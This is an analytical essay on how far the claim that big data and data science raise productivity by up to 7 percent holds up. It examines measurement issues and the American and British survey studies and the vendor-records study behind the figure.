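# Productivity gains from big data and data science in firms and governments: how strong is the 7 percent estimate?

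## The 7 percent claim and how firm productivity is measured

Firms and governments use big data and data science to collect and analyse records on a scale that older office methods could not manage. These records include card payments, sensor readings, satellite images and the text of millions of job adverts. Economists have tried to measure how much this work raises productivity, the output that an organisation gets from its inputs. Arthur Turrell (2025), in *Cutting through Complexity*, a chapter on how data science can help policymakers, cited earlier research for the possibility that these methods raise productivity "by as much as 7%". When SFI Press (2026), the Santa Fe Institute's publisher, published the chapter in a book, Turrell's bibliography still listed the two studies behind the figure.

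Both are studies of firms. *Strength in Numbers* (Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim, 2011) compared 179 large US companies and estimated the gain at 5 to 6 percent. *The Effect of Big Data and Analytics on Firm Performance* (Müller, Fay and vom Brocke, 2018) used records of the analytics systems that 814 companies owned and estimated it at 3 to 7 percent. The 7 percent figure is therefore the top of one study's range for companies, while the chapter that repeats it is about policymakers.

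Turrell expects the gains to come from automating processes, from better or more timely information for decisions, and from language models that help people write, code or learn. Gains from language models cannot be part of the 7 percent, because the company data behind it end in 2009 and 2014, years before such models were in general use. Turrell also cites a European Commission report on AI in public services, which found limited evidence of large-scale benefits so far.

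### What the terms cover

Data-driven decision making is the management practice of basing decisions more on data and its analysis than on intuition. It doesn't require any particular technology. For example, a shopkeeper practises it by checking last year's receipts before ordering Christmas stock.

Big data analytics is a narrower term because it applies only to certain kinds of data. *Big Data and Firm-Level Productivity* (Andres, Niebel and Sack, 2024) uses the definition from the EU's official survey of business technology, where big data means data in large volumes, in a variety of complex formats, arriving at high speed. Typical sources are sensors, location signals from phones and vehicles, and social media. Predictive analytics is defined by its purpose, which is to turn past and current data into forecasts of unknown or future events. Its techniques range from ordinary statistical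 models to machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. Data science is the broadest and vaguest of the four terms. Turrell describes it as a discipline that combines programming, statistics and knowledge of the subject to extract value from data of any type and size. It can include work that involves no forecasting, such as automating a monthly report.

AI overlaps with all of these categories but is not the same as any of them. Machine learning is a branch of AI and also a tool of predictive analytics, and Turrell counts the output of language models as data science. Andres and colleagues state that AI does not equal big data analytics, though they add that AI work requires the capacity to handle very large amounts of data. A bakery chain that forecasts bread sales with a decades-old statistical formula is doing predictive analytics, but few people would call it AI.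 An office that drafts its letters with a chatbot uses AI but may not analyse any of its own data. Neither study set out to measure the effect of AI, so the 7 percent figure is not an estimate of that effect.

### Productivity in one invented firm

A hypothetical furniture maker with 50 employees sells €10 million worth of tables in a year and spends €6 million on timber, varnish, electricity and haulage. Its gross output is roughly its total sales, €10 million. Its value added is the €4 million left after subtracting the cost of the materials and services it bought from others. It pays its workers, lenders and owners out of this €4 million.

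Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. With value added as the output, the furniture maker produces €80,000 per worker, or €50 an hour if each person works 1,600 hours a year. According to the OECD's *Measuring Productivity* (2001), analysts compute this value-added version more often than any other productivity statistic. It is simple to compute but easily misread. Suppose the firm buys new saws that increase its stock of equipment by 10 percent, and value added then rises by 5 percent with the same 50 people. Labour productivity has risen 5 percent, but part of the increase comes from the new saws.

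Total factor productivity subtracts the contribution of the saws. If 10 percent more equipment normally brings about 3 percent more value added in this industry, then roughly 2 percentage points of the 5 percent increase remain unexplained, and these are the growth in total factor productivity. De Loecker and Syverson (2021), in *An Industrial Organization Perspective on Productivity*, regard it as often the better concept, because a firm cannot raise it just by adding machines, but they grant that labour productivity is often easier to measure. The unexplained part includes the effects of everything the researcher did not observe, such as good managers, loyal customers, accounting errors and luck, as well as any effect of data analysis.

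The remainder is also large. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within a typical narrow US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. An effect of 5 or 7 percent is small compared with differences of that size, and many other things could produce it.

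The choice between gross output and value added can substantially change the measured productivity gain. Suppose better use of data lets the furniture maker sell 5 percent more tables, at the same prices, from the same workers, machines and materials. Sales rise to €10.5 million. Purchases stay at €6 million, so value added rises from €4 million to €4.5 million, or 12.5 percent. Two studies could correctly report gains of 5 percent and 12.5 percent for the same improvement because they use different bases for the percentage.

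### Adding data use to the production function

Researchers do not work out the remainder firm by firm with a rule of thumb about saws. They estimate a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its inputs, on hundreds or thousands of firms at once. The usual choice is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A × K^α × L^β × M^γ

Here Y is output, K is capital (buildings and equipment), L is labour, M is purchased materials and services, and A is total factor productivity. With value added as the output, M drops out. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which standard regression software can handle:

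ln Y = ln A + α ln K + β ln L + γ ln M

The exponents have become ordinary coefficients. If β is 0.25, a firm with 1 percent more labour has about 0.25 percent more output, other inputs being equal. To study data, the researcher splits ln A into a constant c, a term for data use D, and an unexplained rest u:

ln Y = c + α ln K + β ln L + γ ln M + δD + u

The debate over the 7 percent is about δ. In the simplest case, D is 1 for firms that use the tool and 0 for firms that do not, and δ is the gap in log output between a user and a non-user with the same inputs. The exact percentage difference in output is 100 × (e^δ − 1), where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Small values of δ can be read approximately as percentages, since 0.05 means 5.1 percent and 0.07 means 7.3 percent. Larger values cannot, since 0.30 means 35 percent.

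D is often a score built from several survey answers. Researchers usually rescale it so that the average firm scores 0 and one standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms differ, counts as 1. Then δ compares two firms whose scores are one standard deviation apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a firm one standard deviation above the average outscores about 84 percent of the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this type of score, so their 5 to 6 percent is a gap between heavier users of data and lighter users, who may also have used some data.

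The equation also describes levels of output, not growth rates. Two firms might both produce 100 and grow by 1 percent a year. If one gains 7 percent from data, its output jumps to 107 and then keeps growing at 1 percent, so it stays 7 percent ahead. If data instead added 7 percentage points to its growth every year, it would produce almost twice as much as the other firm after a decade. An estimate of δ supports only the first interpretation. If the 7 percent gain arrived gradually over ten years, it would add a little under 0.7 percentage points to annual growth during that period and nothing afterwards.

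### Selection, reverse causality and noise

A regression can estimate δ on any set of firms, but δ may not be the effect of data, because nobody assigns data tools to firms at random.

Selection is the tendency of firms that are already better run to adopt data tools. Suppose adopters have better managers, enough to make them 4 percent more productive, and the data tools themselves add 2 percent. If the equation has no term for management, the estimated effect of data will be about 6 percent. Syverson describes a survey that gives some evidence of how large this error could be. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen and their team interviewed managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in four countries and scored the firms' management practices. Moving from the lower quartile of the scores to the upper quartile was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 percent higher total factor productivity,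 nearly the same range as the 3 to 7 percent for big data. Selection could clearly produce a figure of this size even if data tools had no effect, but its actual contribution may be smaller, since the overlap between good management and data use may be modest.

With reverse causality the arrow runs from productivity to data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name the most likely route: firms that perform well have spare resources, and they can spend them on all sorts of new projects, analytics among them. This too pushes the estimate up. (One can imagine the opposite, a failing firm that buys analytics as a rescue, which would push it down, but the literature worries mainly about the rich firms.)

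Noisy measurement of data use usually has the opposite effect, making the estimated gain too small. When one executive answers a survey about how much a company of 6,000 people relies on data, the answer depends partly on who that executive is. A yes-or-no question treats a firm that occasionally checks its web traffic the same as one that runs its factories on sensor readings. A blog post for statistics students, *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024), explains how such errors affect estimates. Random error in the outcome, here output, adds to the unexplained part u and makes the estimate less precise. Random error in the explanatory variable spreads the firms out along the horizontal axis without changing their output, which flattens the fitted line. In the textbook case with a single explanatory variable, if half of the variance in a data-use score is error,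 the estimated slope is half the true one, so a real gain of 6 percent per point would be estimated as 3 percent.

So the true effect behind a published estimate of 5 percent could be 2 percent or 8 percent, depending on which of these errors is larger, and readers can't tell which from the estimate alone.

### The standard remedies

The simplest remedy is to add control variables, which are measured traits such as industry, year, workers' education or the number of IT staff, so that the equation compares firms that are alike in those respects. Controls can't account for differences that nobody has measured. They can also hide part of the effect being studied. If analytics raises productivity partly by leading a firm to hire more IT staff, holding IT staff constant removes that part of the gain from the estimate.

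Firm fixed effects compare each firm with itself over time, which removes the influence of any permanent trait, measured or not, such as a good location or a long-standing culture of careful management. This can change the estimate considerably. In *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?* (2023), the coefficient on big data use is statistically indistinguishable from zero once firm and year fixed effects are included, and its sign depends on whether the outcome is labour productivity in the same year or two years later. This null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because most firms' data use changes little from year to year. Errors therefore make up a larger share of the recorded changes than of the recorded levels, which biases the estimate further toward zero. Fixed effects also cannot separate the effect of analytics from that of a better boss hired in the same year.

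An instrumental variable is something that affects output only by changing adoption. For example, a software vendor might open offices in some cities and not others, for reasons unrelated to the local firms. If firms near an office are 20 percentage points more likely to adopt and are on average 1 percent more productive, the implied effect of adoption is 1 divided by 0.20, or 5 percent. The textbook chapter *instrumental variables* gives the general formula, a ratio of two covariances. The method deals with selection, reverse causality and random noise in the adoption measure, but only if the instrument has no other effect on output. If the vendor chose prosperous cities, some of the 1 percent difference would come from that prosperity, and dividing by 0.20 would multiply the error by five.

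Timing offers another check. If data tools cause the gain, adopters should pull ahead only after adoption. Researchers can check whether adopters were already ahead in the years before the purchase, when the tool could not have had any effect. They can also measure the gain from the day a system goes live instead of the day the firm bought it, since a firm that has not yet switched its system on has the same spare cash but none of the benefit. This test can still mislead if a firm adopts just as its performance improves for other reasons.

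Random assignment is the best remedy. If a lottery decides which firms get a tool, both groups will have about the same mix of well-run and badly run firms, so a later difference in output beyond what chance would produce can be attributed to the tool. But researchers can't order a random half of large corporations to rely on data for five years, so experiments tend to test one tool on small businesses over a short period.

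### Sales are not quantities

None of these remedies touches a problem in Y itself. Most company data record sales revenue. They seldom record how many tables the furniture maker built. Researchers correct for inflation with an average price index for the industry, but a firm that charges more than its competitors still appears to produce more. De Loecker and Syverson write the relation as an identity in logarithms:

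revenue productivity = ln P + physical productivity

where P is the firm's price. If the furniture maker studies its customers' buying habits and finds that it can charge 5 percent more without losing a sale, its revenue rises by 5 percent and so does its measured productivity, although it has not made one extra table. For data tools this is a live worry, because setting prices is one of the things firms use them for. Turrell's own examples include a machine-learning model that predicts clothing prices from text and images, built to help with Amazon's pricing.

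Measuring output by revenue can understate or overstate a firm's productivity gains. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Producers with high physical productivity tended to charge less, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. A firm that uses data to cut its costs and passes the saving on to its customers will therefore look less improved than it is. When a higher price reflects a better product, revenue is a fairer measure than physical quantity, but revenue figures cannot distinguish better products from higher prices for the same product. This limitation applies to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who measure output as the logarithm of sales.

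Accounts also leave out much of what a firm builds for itself. When staff spend a year cleaning customer records and learning to use them, their wages count as an input, but the database and know-how they create do not count as output. De Loecker and Syverson show that measured productivity therefore dips at first, then rises above its true level once the unrecorded asset starts to raise output. A study may understate the gain if it measures firms early in adoption and overstate it if it measures them late.

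Government departments mostly have no sales to record, and Turrell says public-sector outputs are hard to "count", so the furniture maker's calculation can't easily be applied to them.

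## A survey of 179 large US firms

For the older of the two studies behind the 7 percent figure, Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the consultancy McKinsey in 2008 to survey senior human resources managers and chief information officers at large, publicly traded US companies. They received answers from 330 firms and had complete data for 179 of them. The typical firm had about $2.3 billion in annual sales, 172 IT employees and roughly 6,000 other employees.

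### How the researchers scored data use

The score for data use combines three answers from the human resources manager, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Managers rated what their company usually bases decisions to create a new product or service on, from 1 for experience or expertise to 5 for data. They also rated the statements that the company depends on data to support its decisions and that it has the data it needs to make them. The average answer was 3.85 for depending on data in general but only 2.97 for using data to decide on new products. The researchers rescaled each answer to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, added the three, and rescaled the sum in the same way.

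The third statement is about having data, not using it. A human resources manager may also know little about how the product team makes decisions.

Cronbach's alpha is a common check on whether several answers measure one underlying thing. For rescaled answers it depends only on the number of questions and on the average correlation r between them. With three questions the formula is:

α = 3r / (1 + 2r)

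Alpha would be 0 if the three answers were unrelated and 1 if they always moved together. Researchers often look for 0.7 or more, but here alpha is 0.58, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.32 between the answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that a firm can adopt one part of data-driven decision making without the others, for instance by using data to develop products but not to run its offices. That is plausible, but it also means that two firms with the same score may be doing quite different things.

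Taken at face value, an alpha of 0.58 means that 58 percent of the variance in the score reflects what the three answers share, and the rest is noise. With a single explanatory variable, that much noise would shrink a true effect of 8 percent to an estimate of about 4.6 percent, so the low alpha is a reason to suspect that the published figure is too small. But the answers may agree partly because one person gave all three, and alpha doesn't separate this from real agreement. A manager who is proud of the company may rate everything highly, and if proud managers tend to work at successful companies, this would bias the estimate upward.

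### The estimates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched the scores to company accounts for 2005 to 2009, which gave them 681 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They estimated a Cobb-Douglas production function with the logarithm of sales as output. They used materials, capital, IT employees and other employees as inputs, and controlled for industry, year and average wage.

In the main regression, the coefficient on data use is 0.046, which means that firms one standard deviation higher on the score had about 4.6 percent more output from the same measured inputs. With two more controls, for the firm's appetite for innovation and the weight it gives to education in hiring, the coefficient is 0.045 with a standard error of 0.017. The 95 percent interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from about 1 to 8 percent. With instrumental variables, the coefficient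 rises to 0.059, but the standard error nearly doubles to 0.031. The interval then runs from just below zero to about 12 percent, so the result misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

The abstract summarizes the gain as "5-6%". The 5 comes from rounding the ordinary estimates of 4.5 and 4.6 percent, and the 6 comes from the instrumental-variables estimate, which is much less precise. The abstract also attributes the gain to "firms that adopt" data-driven decision making, although every firm in the sample has a score and the study has no separate group of adopters. Converting a gap of one standard deviation into a gap between adopters and non-adopters requires further assumptions. In a 2011 Digitopoly blog post, *Data-driven Decision-making*, Brynjolfsson gave the result as "about 5%".

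The paper does not report a 7 percent productivity gain. Its coefficients close to 0.07 come from regressions on return on assets and return on equity, which measure profitability rather than productivity.

In an April draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured output by value added, a result that the December 2011 version leaves out. The estimate was 0.052 with a standard error of 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They treated this as agreeing with the estimate for sales, since both are close to 5 percent. But value added is sales minus materials, and materials came to a little over half of sales in these firms, so a gain of nearly 5 percent in sales with unchanged materials would raise value added by about 11 percent. The interval around 0.052 includes both 11 percent and zero, so this regression provides little evidence either way.

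The input measures also have weaknesses. The survey asked for the number of IT staff only in 2008. For the other years, the researchers took figures from an earlier dataset, interpolated, or worked backwards from budgets. They call the result "less than ideal" and argue that the remaining noise probably biases their results toward zero. Noise in the data-use score does have that effect, but noise in a control variable can have the opposite one. If the IT staff figures are inaccurate, the coefficient on data use may include some of the benefit of good IT. This bias is probably small here, because the correlation between data use and IT staff is only 0.145.

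### One score for five years

The 681 observations contain only 179 measurements of data use. Each firm answered the survey once, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues attached the same score to all of its years in the sample. They allowed for this repetition when they calculated the standard errors, but it leaves them unable to use firm fixed effects. The method subtracts each firm's own average from every variable, so that only changes over time remain. Sales, staff and capital all change from year to year. The data-use score does not, and the subtraction leaves nothing:

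D − (D + D + D + D + D) / 5 = 0

With no variation left in D, its coefficient cannot be estimated. All the paper's evidence therefore comes from comparing different firms, and any lasting difference between heavy and light users of data, such as better managers, can be mistaken for an effect of data.

The researchers checked whether a 2008 score could reasonably be applied to earlier years. They took the 72 firms with complete records for all five years and split the period in two. The coefficient was 0.054 for 2005 to 2007 and 0.052 for 2008 to 2009. This supports their conclusion that using one score for the whole period had not distorted the result. But it doesn't help show causation, because a steady lead is equally consistent with data use raising output all along and with a permanent advantage unrelated to data. Evidence that firms pulled ahead after they changed their habits would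 have been more telling, and Brynjolfsson and McElheran (2017) later reported that pattern for US factories.

### Could the instruments raise output directly?

Without repeated surveys, the case for causation depends on the instrumental variables, which must affect output only through data use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose three: the firm's age, how easily it can change its organisation, and how consistent its practices are across units.

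The argument for using firm age is that old companies have settled routines and find new methods harder to adopt. Older firms in this sample did score lower on data use. But age could affect output in other ways. Old firms have had longer to learn their trade, which would make them more productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues correctly point out that this would bias their estimate downward, because the firms that use less data would have an advantage of their own. The bias would be upward if young firms are more productive for reasons unrelated to data, such as newer equipment or better products. To guard against this, the researchers control for innovation, but they measure it with survey answers that mostly concern what IT does for the business, which would not capture the advantage of a modern factory.

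British evidence suggests that the worry is real. Bakhshi, Bravo-Biosca and Mateos-Garcia (2014), in *The analytical firm*, studied 500 UK companies and found that older firms were, if anything, slightly less productive than younger ones with similar inputs, and that a firm's age was not correlated with its use of online data. Their companies are smaller and mostly private, so the same may not hold for large US corporations. In a sample like theirs, however, age would fail as an instrument because it doesn't predict data use and may affect productivity directly.

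Ease of organisational change is harder to defend as an instrument. The researchers measured it from managers' ratings of whether six things help or hinder change at their company: the skills of the staff, employment contracts, work rules, organisational culture, customer relationships and the involvement of senior management. Skilled staff, committed senior managers and loyal customers raise output whether or not a firm uses data. These factors are close to the differences between firms that an instrument is supposed to get around. In April Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that the measure might be affected by the problem it was meant to solve. Their version at that point also included financial resources, the same spare money that features in the reverse-causality explanation. The list of questions in the December version omits financial resources.

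The third instrument is consistency. Discovering from data that a new shop layout sells more takes the same effort whether the firm can use the layout in one branch or in 500, so a company that runs all its branches alike has more reason to look for such discoveries. But such a company can also spread good ideas that don't come from data, such as one branch manager's faster way to unload lorries. Consistency may also save money directly, through shared training and bulk purchasing. The measure also includes a question about how effective the firm's IT is at building consistent systems, while the production function controls only for the number of IT staff and not for how good they are.

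The two survey-based instruments have a further problem. Their questions went largely to the same human resources managers who rated their company's use of data. Instruments remove measurement error only if their own errors are unrelated to it, but an optimistic respondent who overstates data use is likely to overstate flexibility and consistency as well.

### What the statistical tests can detect

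Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their instruments pass the usual tests. The first-stage F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instruments together predict data use, is 20, above the conventional minimum of 10. This rules out the erratic results that can occur when instruments are barely related to data use. It does not test whether the instruments affect output other than through data use.

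The Sargan test comes closer to that question. Any one of the three instruments would be enough to produce an estimate, so the researchers can check whether the different instruments lead to different answers. The p-value is 0.75, meaning that any disagreement between them is well within what chance would produce. But instruments can agree because they share a bias. Suppose the true effect of data use is 2 percent per standard deviation. Suppose also that each instrument, when it is one point higher, goes with 0.3 standard deviations more data use and directly adds 1.2 percent to output, because all three are really signs of a well-run firm. Each instrument then gives the same estimate:

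(0.3 × 2 + 1.2) / 0.3 = 6 percent

The estimate could be three times too large without the Sargan test detecting the error. This is a realistic worry because flexibility and consistency are both plausible signs of good management.

The Sargan test did indicate a problem in one case, the regression for asset utilisation, which relates a firm's sales to its assets. The p-value was 0.04, and the researchers acknowledge that this casts doubt on using the instruments there. That regression and the productivity regression both have the logarithm of sales as their outcome, though they hold different things constant. If the instruments affect sales by some other route in one of them, the other is unlikely to be entirely free of the problem.

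The Hausman test compares the instrumental-variables estimate (0.059) with the ordinary one (0.045). Its p-value is 0.67, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that any bias in the ordinary estimate is small. That inference depends on the instruments being valid. If they favour well-run firms just as the ordinary comparison does, both estimates will be too high by similar amounts and the test will not detect the bias.

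The Hausman test would have little power here even with perfect instruments. With standard errors of 0.017 and 0.031, the usual formula implies that the two estimates must differ by about 5 percentage points for the test to reject the ordinary estimate at the 5 percent level. If data use had no effect, the whole 4.5 percent was due to selection, and the instruments correctly gave an estimate of zero, the gap would be 4.5 points and the test would still not reject the ordinary estimate.

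Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote more confidently in their December draft than in their April draft, although the numbers hardly changed, and the April wording fits the evidence better. In April, they reported an instrumental-variables estimate of 0.057 with an F-statistic of 16, called their instruments "nonetheless imperfect" and said they could not exclude reverse causality or omitted variables. In December, they wrote that their supplementary analysis suggested a causal effect.

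### Profits, share prices and publication

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined whether data use was linked to profits and stock market value. Firms that used data more heavily had a higher return on equity and more sales per dollar of assets. Their return on assets was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the instrumental-variable estimates, these results became too imprecise to support a conclusion about cause, as the researchers acknowledge.

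The researchers found that investors valued a company's IT more highly when the company scored high on data use. This would make sense if data habits were a hidden asset that makes computers more valuable. The finding looks less secure in the April draft, where the researchers ran a regression that let data use raise the value of IT staff, other employees, buildings and equipment, and other assets all at once. The extra value attached to IT staff fell by more than two thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The December version does not include that regression.

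The study does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues posted it in April 2011 on SSRN, an online repository of working papers, and last revised it that December. The only published version is in the 2011 proceedings of the International Conference on Information Systems, with the same 5 to 6 percent figure. In 2026 the paper still appeared in Brynjolfsson's list of publications, *Research*, with the date April 2011 and no journal. It has been downloaded from SSRN more than 43,000 times.

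### British firms and their online customers

Three years later Bakhshi and colleagues, at the British innovation foundation Nesta, ran a similar study on a different kind of firm. Their 500 companies each had more than 50 employees, with an average of 455. All of them sold through a website, carried advertisements on it, or advertised on other companies' websites. The survey company Ipsos MORI telephoned their chief marketing officers or equivalents in spring 2012. The questions covered only data about online customers, so a factory that relied heavily on sensor readings could score low.

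The overall data score is the average of three sub-scores. The first measures how comprehensively the firm collects online data, such as transactions and what visitors do on its website. The second counts how many of seven analysis and reporting tools the firm uses, from forecasts and dashboards to controlled experiments and text mining. The third, which the researchers call deployment, measures how important online data are in nine kinds of decision, including pricing and business strategy. Alpha for the combined score is 0.8, much higher than in the US study, but as in that study, one person answered for the whole firm.

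Bakhshi and colleagues linked the scores to company accounts for 2006 to 2012 and used value added as output. When they controlled only for basic inputs, industry and year, a firm one standard deviation higher on the data score was about 10 percent more productive. After they added firm age, average pay, the share of revenue earned online, the share of IT staff and two measures of innovation, the coefficient fell to 0.0877 with a standard error of 0.0423, which they describe as a gain of more than 8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 17 percent, so the data are compatible with anything from a negligible gain to a very large one.

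The British figure is almost twice the American one, but it is a percentage of value added. In a firm where value added is 40 percent of sales, an 8.8 percent increase in value added from the same purchases raises sales by only 3.5 percent.

Adding the full set of controls also halved the number of observations, from the basic regression's total to 1,059, because many firms did not supply their IT staffing or their online share of revenue. At most 259 of the 500 supplied both. Firms that gave IT figures were smaller than those that did not, but Bakhshi and colleagues found that this did not alter the link between data and productivity. The result depends more on which controls are included. Average pay is a doubtful control because it may reflect a firm's success as well as its workers' skills. Without it, the coefficient is 0.078 and no longer statistically significant.

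The sub-scores are more informative than the total. With all controls included, analysis and reporting has a coefficient of 0.109 and is clearly significant. Data collection has a coefficient of 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero. This fits the common-sense view that data is of little use unless someone analyses it. More awkwardly, deployment in decisions, the sub-score closest to what Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, is not significant either, with a coefficient of 0.065 and a standard error of 0.039.

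Bakhshi and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that noisy answers might be hiding a real effect. To support this, they split the firms at the median for deployment, and the coefficient became significant at the lenient 10 percent level. But the ratio of the estimate to its standard error rose only from 1.6 to 1.9, which adds little evidence. The British data are best read as neither confirming nor contradicting the US result.

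Among firms that gave employees a lot of freedom to decide how to work, one standard deviation more analysis and reporting was associated with about 19 percent higher productivity, compared with about 5 percent where managers kept decisions to themselves. Bakhshi and colleagues suggest that firms benefit most when employees can act on the data without asking permission. The pattern is weaker when the equation omits average pay.

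The study has the same basic limitation as its American predecessor. The researchers applied a single survey to accounts going back six years, so they could not use firm fixed effects. They did not try instrumental variables either, and they acknowledge that an unobserved factor such as "the disposition of the management" could explain both the data use and the productivity. Replicating the correlation in another country makes it less likely that the US result arose by chance in a sample of 179 firms, but it does not help rule out selection, which would produce the same correlation in both countries.

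Bakhshi and colleagues also cited the earlier US result, giving it as "5%-7%". That upper limit is one percentage point higher than the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported.

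## Software vendor records on 814 companies

Müller and colleagues obtained detailed records from one of the world's largest sellers of big data analytics software, showing the systems that 814 companies owned between 2008 and 2014. They compared these records with the companies' financial results for each year. This avoided relying on managers' opinions, which are an unreliable measure of how much a company uses data. It also let them see what happened when a company started to use more data, which a single survey can't show. The IT University of Copenhagen, where Müller worked, describes the companies as large and international but does not name the vendor.

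The study appeared in 2018 in the *Journal of Management Information Systems*, a leading journal in its field.

### Where the 7 comes from

Across all the companies, live systems were associated with 3.75 percent higher productivity. *Are big data and analytics actually able to increase productivity?*, a summary from the University of Liechtenstein, the other two researchers' institution, also reports gains of 6.7 percent in IT-driven industries and 5.7 percent in highly competitive ones. The researchers found no measurable improvement outside these groups.

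The abstract summarizes these results as "an average of 3–7 percent". The 7 is most likely the 6.7 percent for IT-driven industries, rounded up, since no other average in the universities' summaries is close to 7. The origin of the 3 is less clear, because 3.75 would round to 4. So "up to 7 percent" is an estimate for the companies that seem to gain most, and it is weak evidence about firms in general. As a rough check, the average would be 3.75 percent if 56 percent of the companies with live systems gained 6.7 percent and the rest gained nothing.

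ITU's press release also has a box with ranges for single industries: 5 to 20 percent for oil and gas, 2 to 19 percent for insurance, 2 to 14 percent for banking, finance and real estate, and −2 to 11 percent for wholesale and retail. ITU doesn't explain what these ranges represent. If they are 95 percent confidence intervals, the estimate for oil and gas is about 12.5 percent, give or take 7.5 points, which is too imprecise to plan a budget around. ITU gives retail, banking and telecommunications as examples of the competitive industries, where the gain was almost 6 percent, but the range for wholesale and retail includes zero and a small loss.

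The oil and gas figure needs particular caution because oil prices collapsed in late 2008 and were back above $100 a barrel by 2011. If output means sales, and the correction for prices was imperfect, oil companies that switched on their systems after the crash would appear more productive just because oil prices had risen.

The last line of the box gives the average across all industries as 1.6 percent, less than half the 3.75 percent that ITU gives for the same average in the text of the press release. ITU does not explain the difference. The 3.75 percent has more support, because the University of Liechtenstein also reports it, as does the Danish version of the release, *Big data-investeringer betaler sig, viser ny forskning* (Arildsen, 2018).

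### What yearly records make possible

Yearly records let a researcher compare the same company before and after it starts using a system. Suppose company A has a productivity index of 104 in 2010 and company B has 100. Company A starts using its system in 2011, and by 2014 its index is 112 and company B's is 104. A researcher with only a 2014 survey would see company A 7.7 percent ahead and might attribute the whole gap to its analytics. Yearly records would show that company A was already 4 percent ahead in 2010, so only the growth in the gap, about 3.6 percent, could be an effect of the system.

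In a production function, this comparison takes a separate constant for every firm and another for every year:

ln Y = c(firm) + λ(year) + α ln K + β ln L + γ ln M + δD + u

The firm constants are the fixed effects that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not use, and the year constants account for shocks that affected all firms equally, such as the 2009 recession. The coefficient δ then depends only on firms whose data use D changed during the period.

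The data would allow estimates with firm constants, but the abstract and the universities' summaries don't mention any. They also give no standard errors or instrumental-variables estimates. The 3.75 percent could therefore be a gap between different companies or a change within the same ones, and these deserve very different degrees of trust. According to the abstract, live systems "are associated with" higher productivity, which is a weaker claim than that they cause it.

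The abstract also gives no separate figure for systems that companies had bought but not yet switched on, so it omits the timing check that records of live use would allow.

The vendor's records avoid a bias in the surveys, where managers could overstate how much their companies relied on data. But the records show only whether an analytics system is live, not whether executives use it to make decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much companies relied on data in their decisions, which requires no particular technology. Müller and colleagues measured whether companies had analytics systems running, so the two results don't confirm each other as directly as the similar percentages might make it seem.

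### What one vendor cannot see

The vendor's records show only whether a company had a live system from that vendor. A company without one may have been running a competitor's product or software that its own staff wrote, so the records can't establish that the comparison is with "similar companies that do not use big data solutions", as Müller describes it.

If rival systems work equally well, they shrink the estimate. Let δ be the true gain and s the share of comparison companies with a rival system. Then, in a simple comparison of averages:

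estimated gain = δ × (1 − s)

If the true gain were 6.25 percent and 40 percent of the comparison companies had rival systems, the estimate would be 3.75 percent. The vendor's files don't show how many comparison companies had such systems, but among big companies in 2014 some surely did.

Other errors push the estimate up instead. Software salespeople seek out companies with money to spend, so a vendor's customers are likely to include many that were already doing well. Companies also rarely install analytics on its own. ITU puts the cost for a large enterprise at several tens of millions of dollars, which covers hardware, software, new staff with data skills and integration with existing systems. A company making this investment may also be digitalising the rest of its business, and firm constants cannot separate the effects of changes made at the same time.

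The size of the implied return is another reason for doubt. If the percentage applies to sales, a 3.75 percent gain at a company with $2 billion in sales is worth $75 million a year from the same inputs, and a $50 million system would pay for itself in eight months. Few investments are that good, and large companies would have rushed to make this one. Either the projects had heavy costs that the accounts don't show, or part of the 3.75 percent is not due to the software.

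Failed projects are one such cost. *Big Data Analytics and Firm Productivity* (2023), Patrick Mikalef's review of 94 studies for the Swedish government agency Tillväxtanalys, concluded that most investments in big data analytics never get past the prototype stage. An estimate for live systems leaves these out. If four projects in ten go live and each of the four raises productivity by 3.75 percent, the average gain per project started is 1.5 percent. The lower figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to start a project. Mikalef also found that the gains usually take one to three years to arrive, so systems that went live in 2013 or 2014 may have had too little time to show their full effect.

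### Do the gains really differ between industries?

The split by industry matters a great deal for the 7 percent figure, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A common mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because a study found a gain in one and not in the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the 6.7 percent estimate for IT-driven industries had a standard error of 2.5 points, and that the estimate for the remaining industries was 2 percent with the same standard error. Only the 6.7 percent would be statistically significant, but the difference of 4.7 points would have a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points, and chance could easily produce it. The abstract's phrase "did not detect" is accurate because it allows for a gain too small for the study to find.

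The highest of several estimates also tends to be too high, because it is the one that chance is most likely to have inflated. If the true gain were 3.75 percent everywhere, and researchers estimated it in four independent groups with a standard error of 2 percentage points each, the highest estimate would average about 5.8 percent.

The researchers had, however, planned to look for such differences. The study was part of Fay's doctoral project, and *On the relationship between advanced analytics and business value*, a University of Liechtenstein description of a dissertation project on this question, lists aims that include finding the conditions that limit the gains and estimating the payoff in various industries. Fay, Müller and vom Brocke (2016) had also set out five hypotheses before testing them in *Disentangling the Relationship Between the Adoption of In-Memory Computing and Firm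 Performance*, a related study of software that speeds up analysis by holding data in a computer's working memory. This makes it less likely that the team tried dozens of splits and published the most flattering one, but the result for whichever group shows the largest gain could still be partly due to luck.

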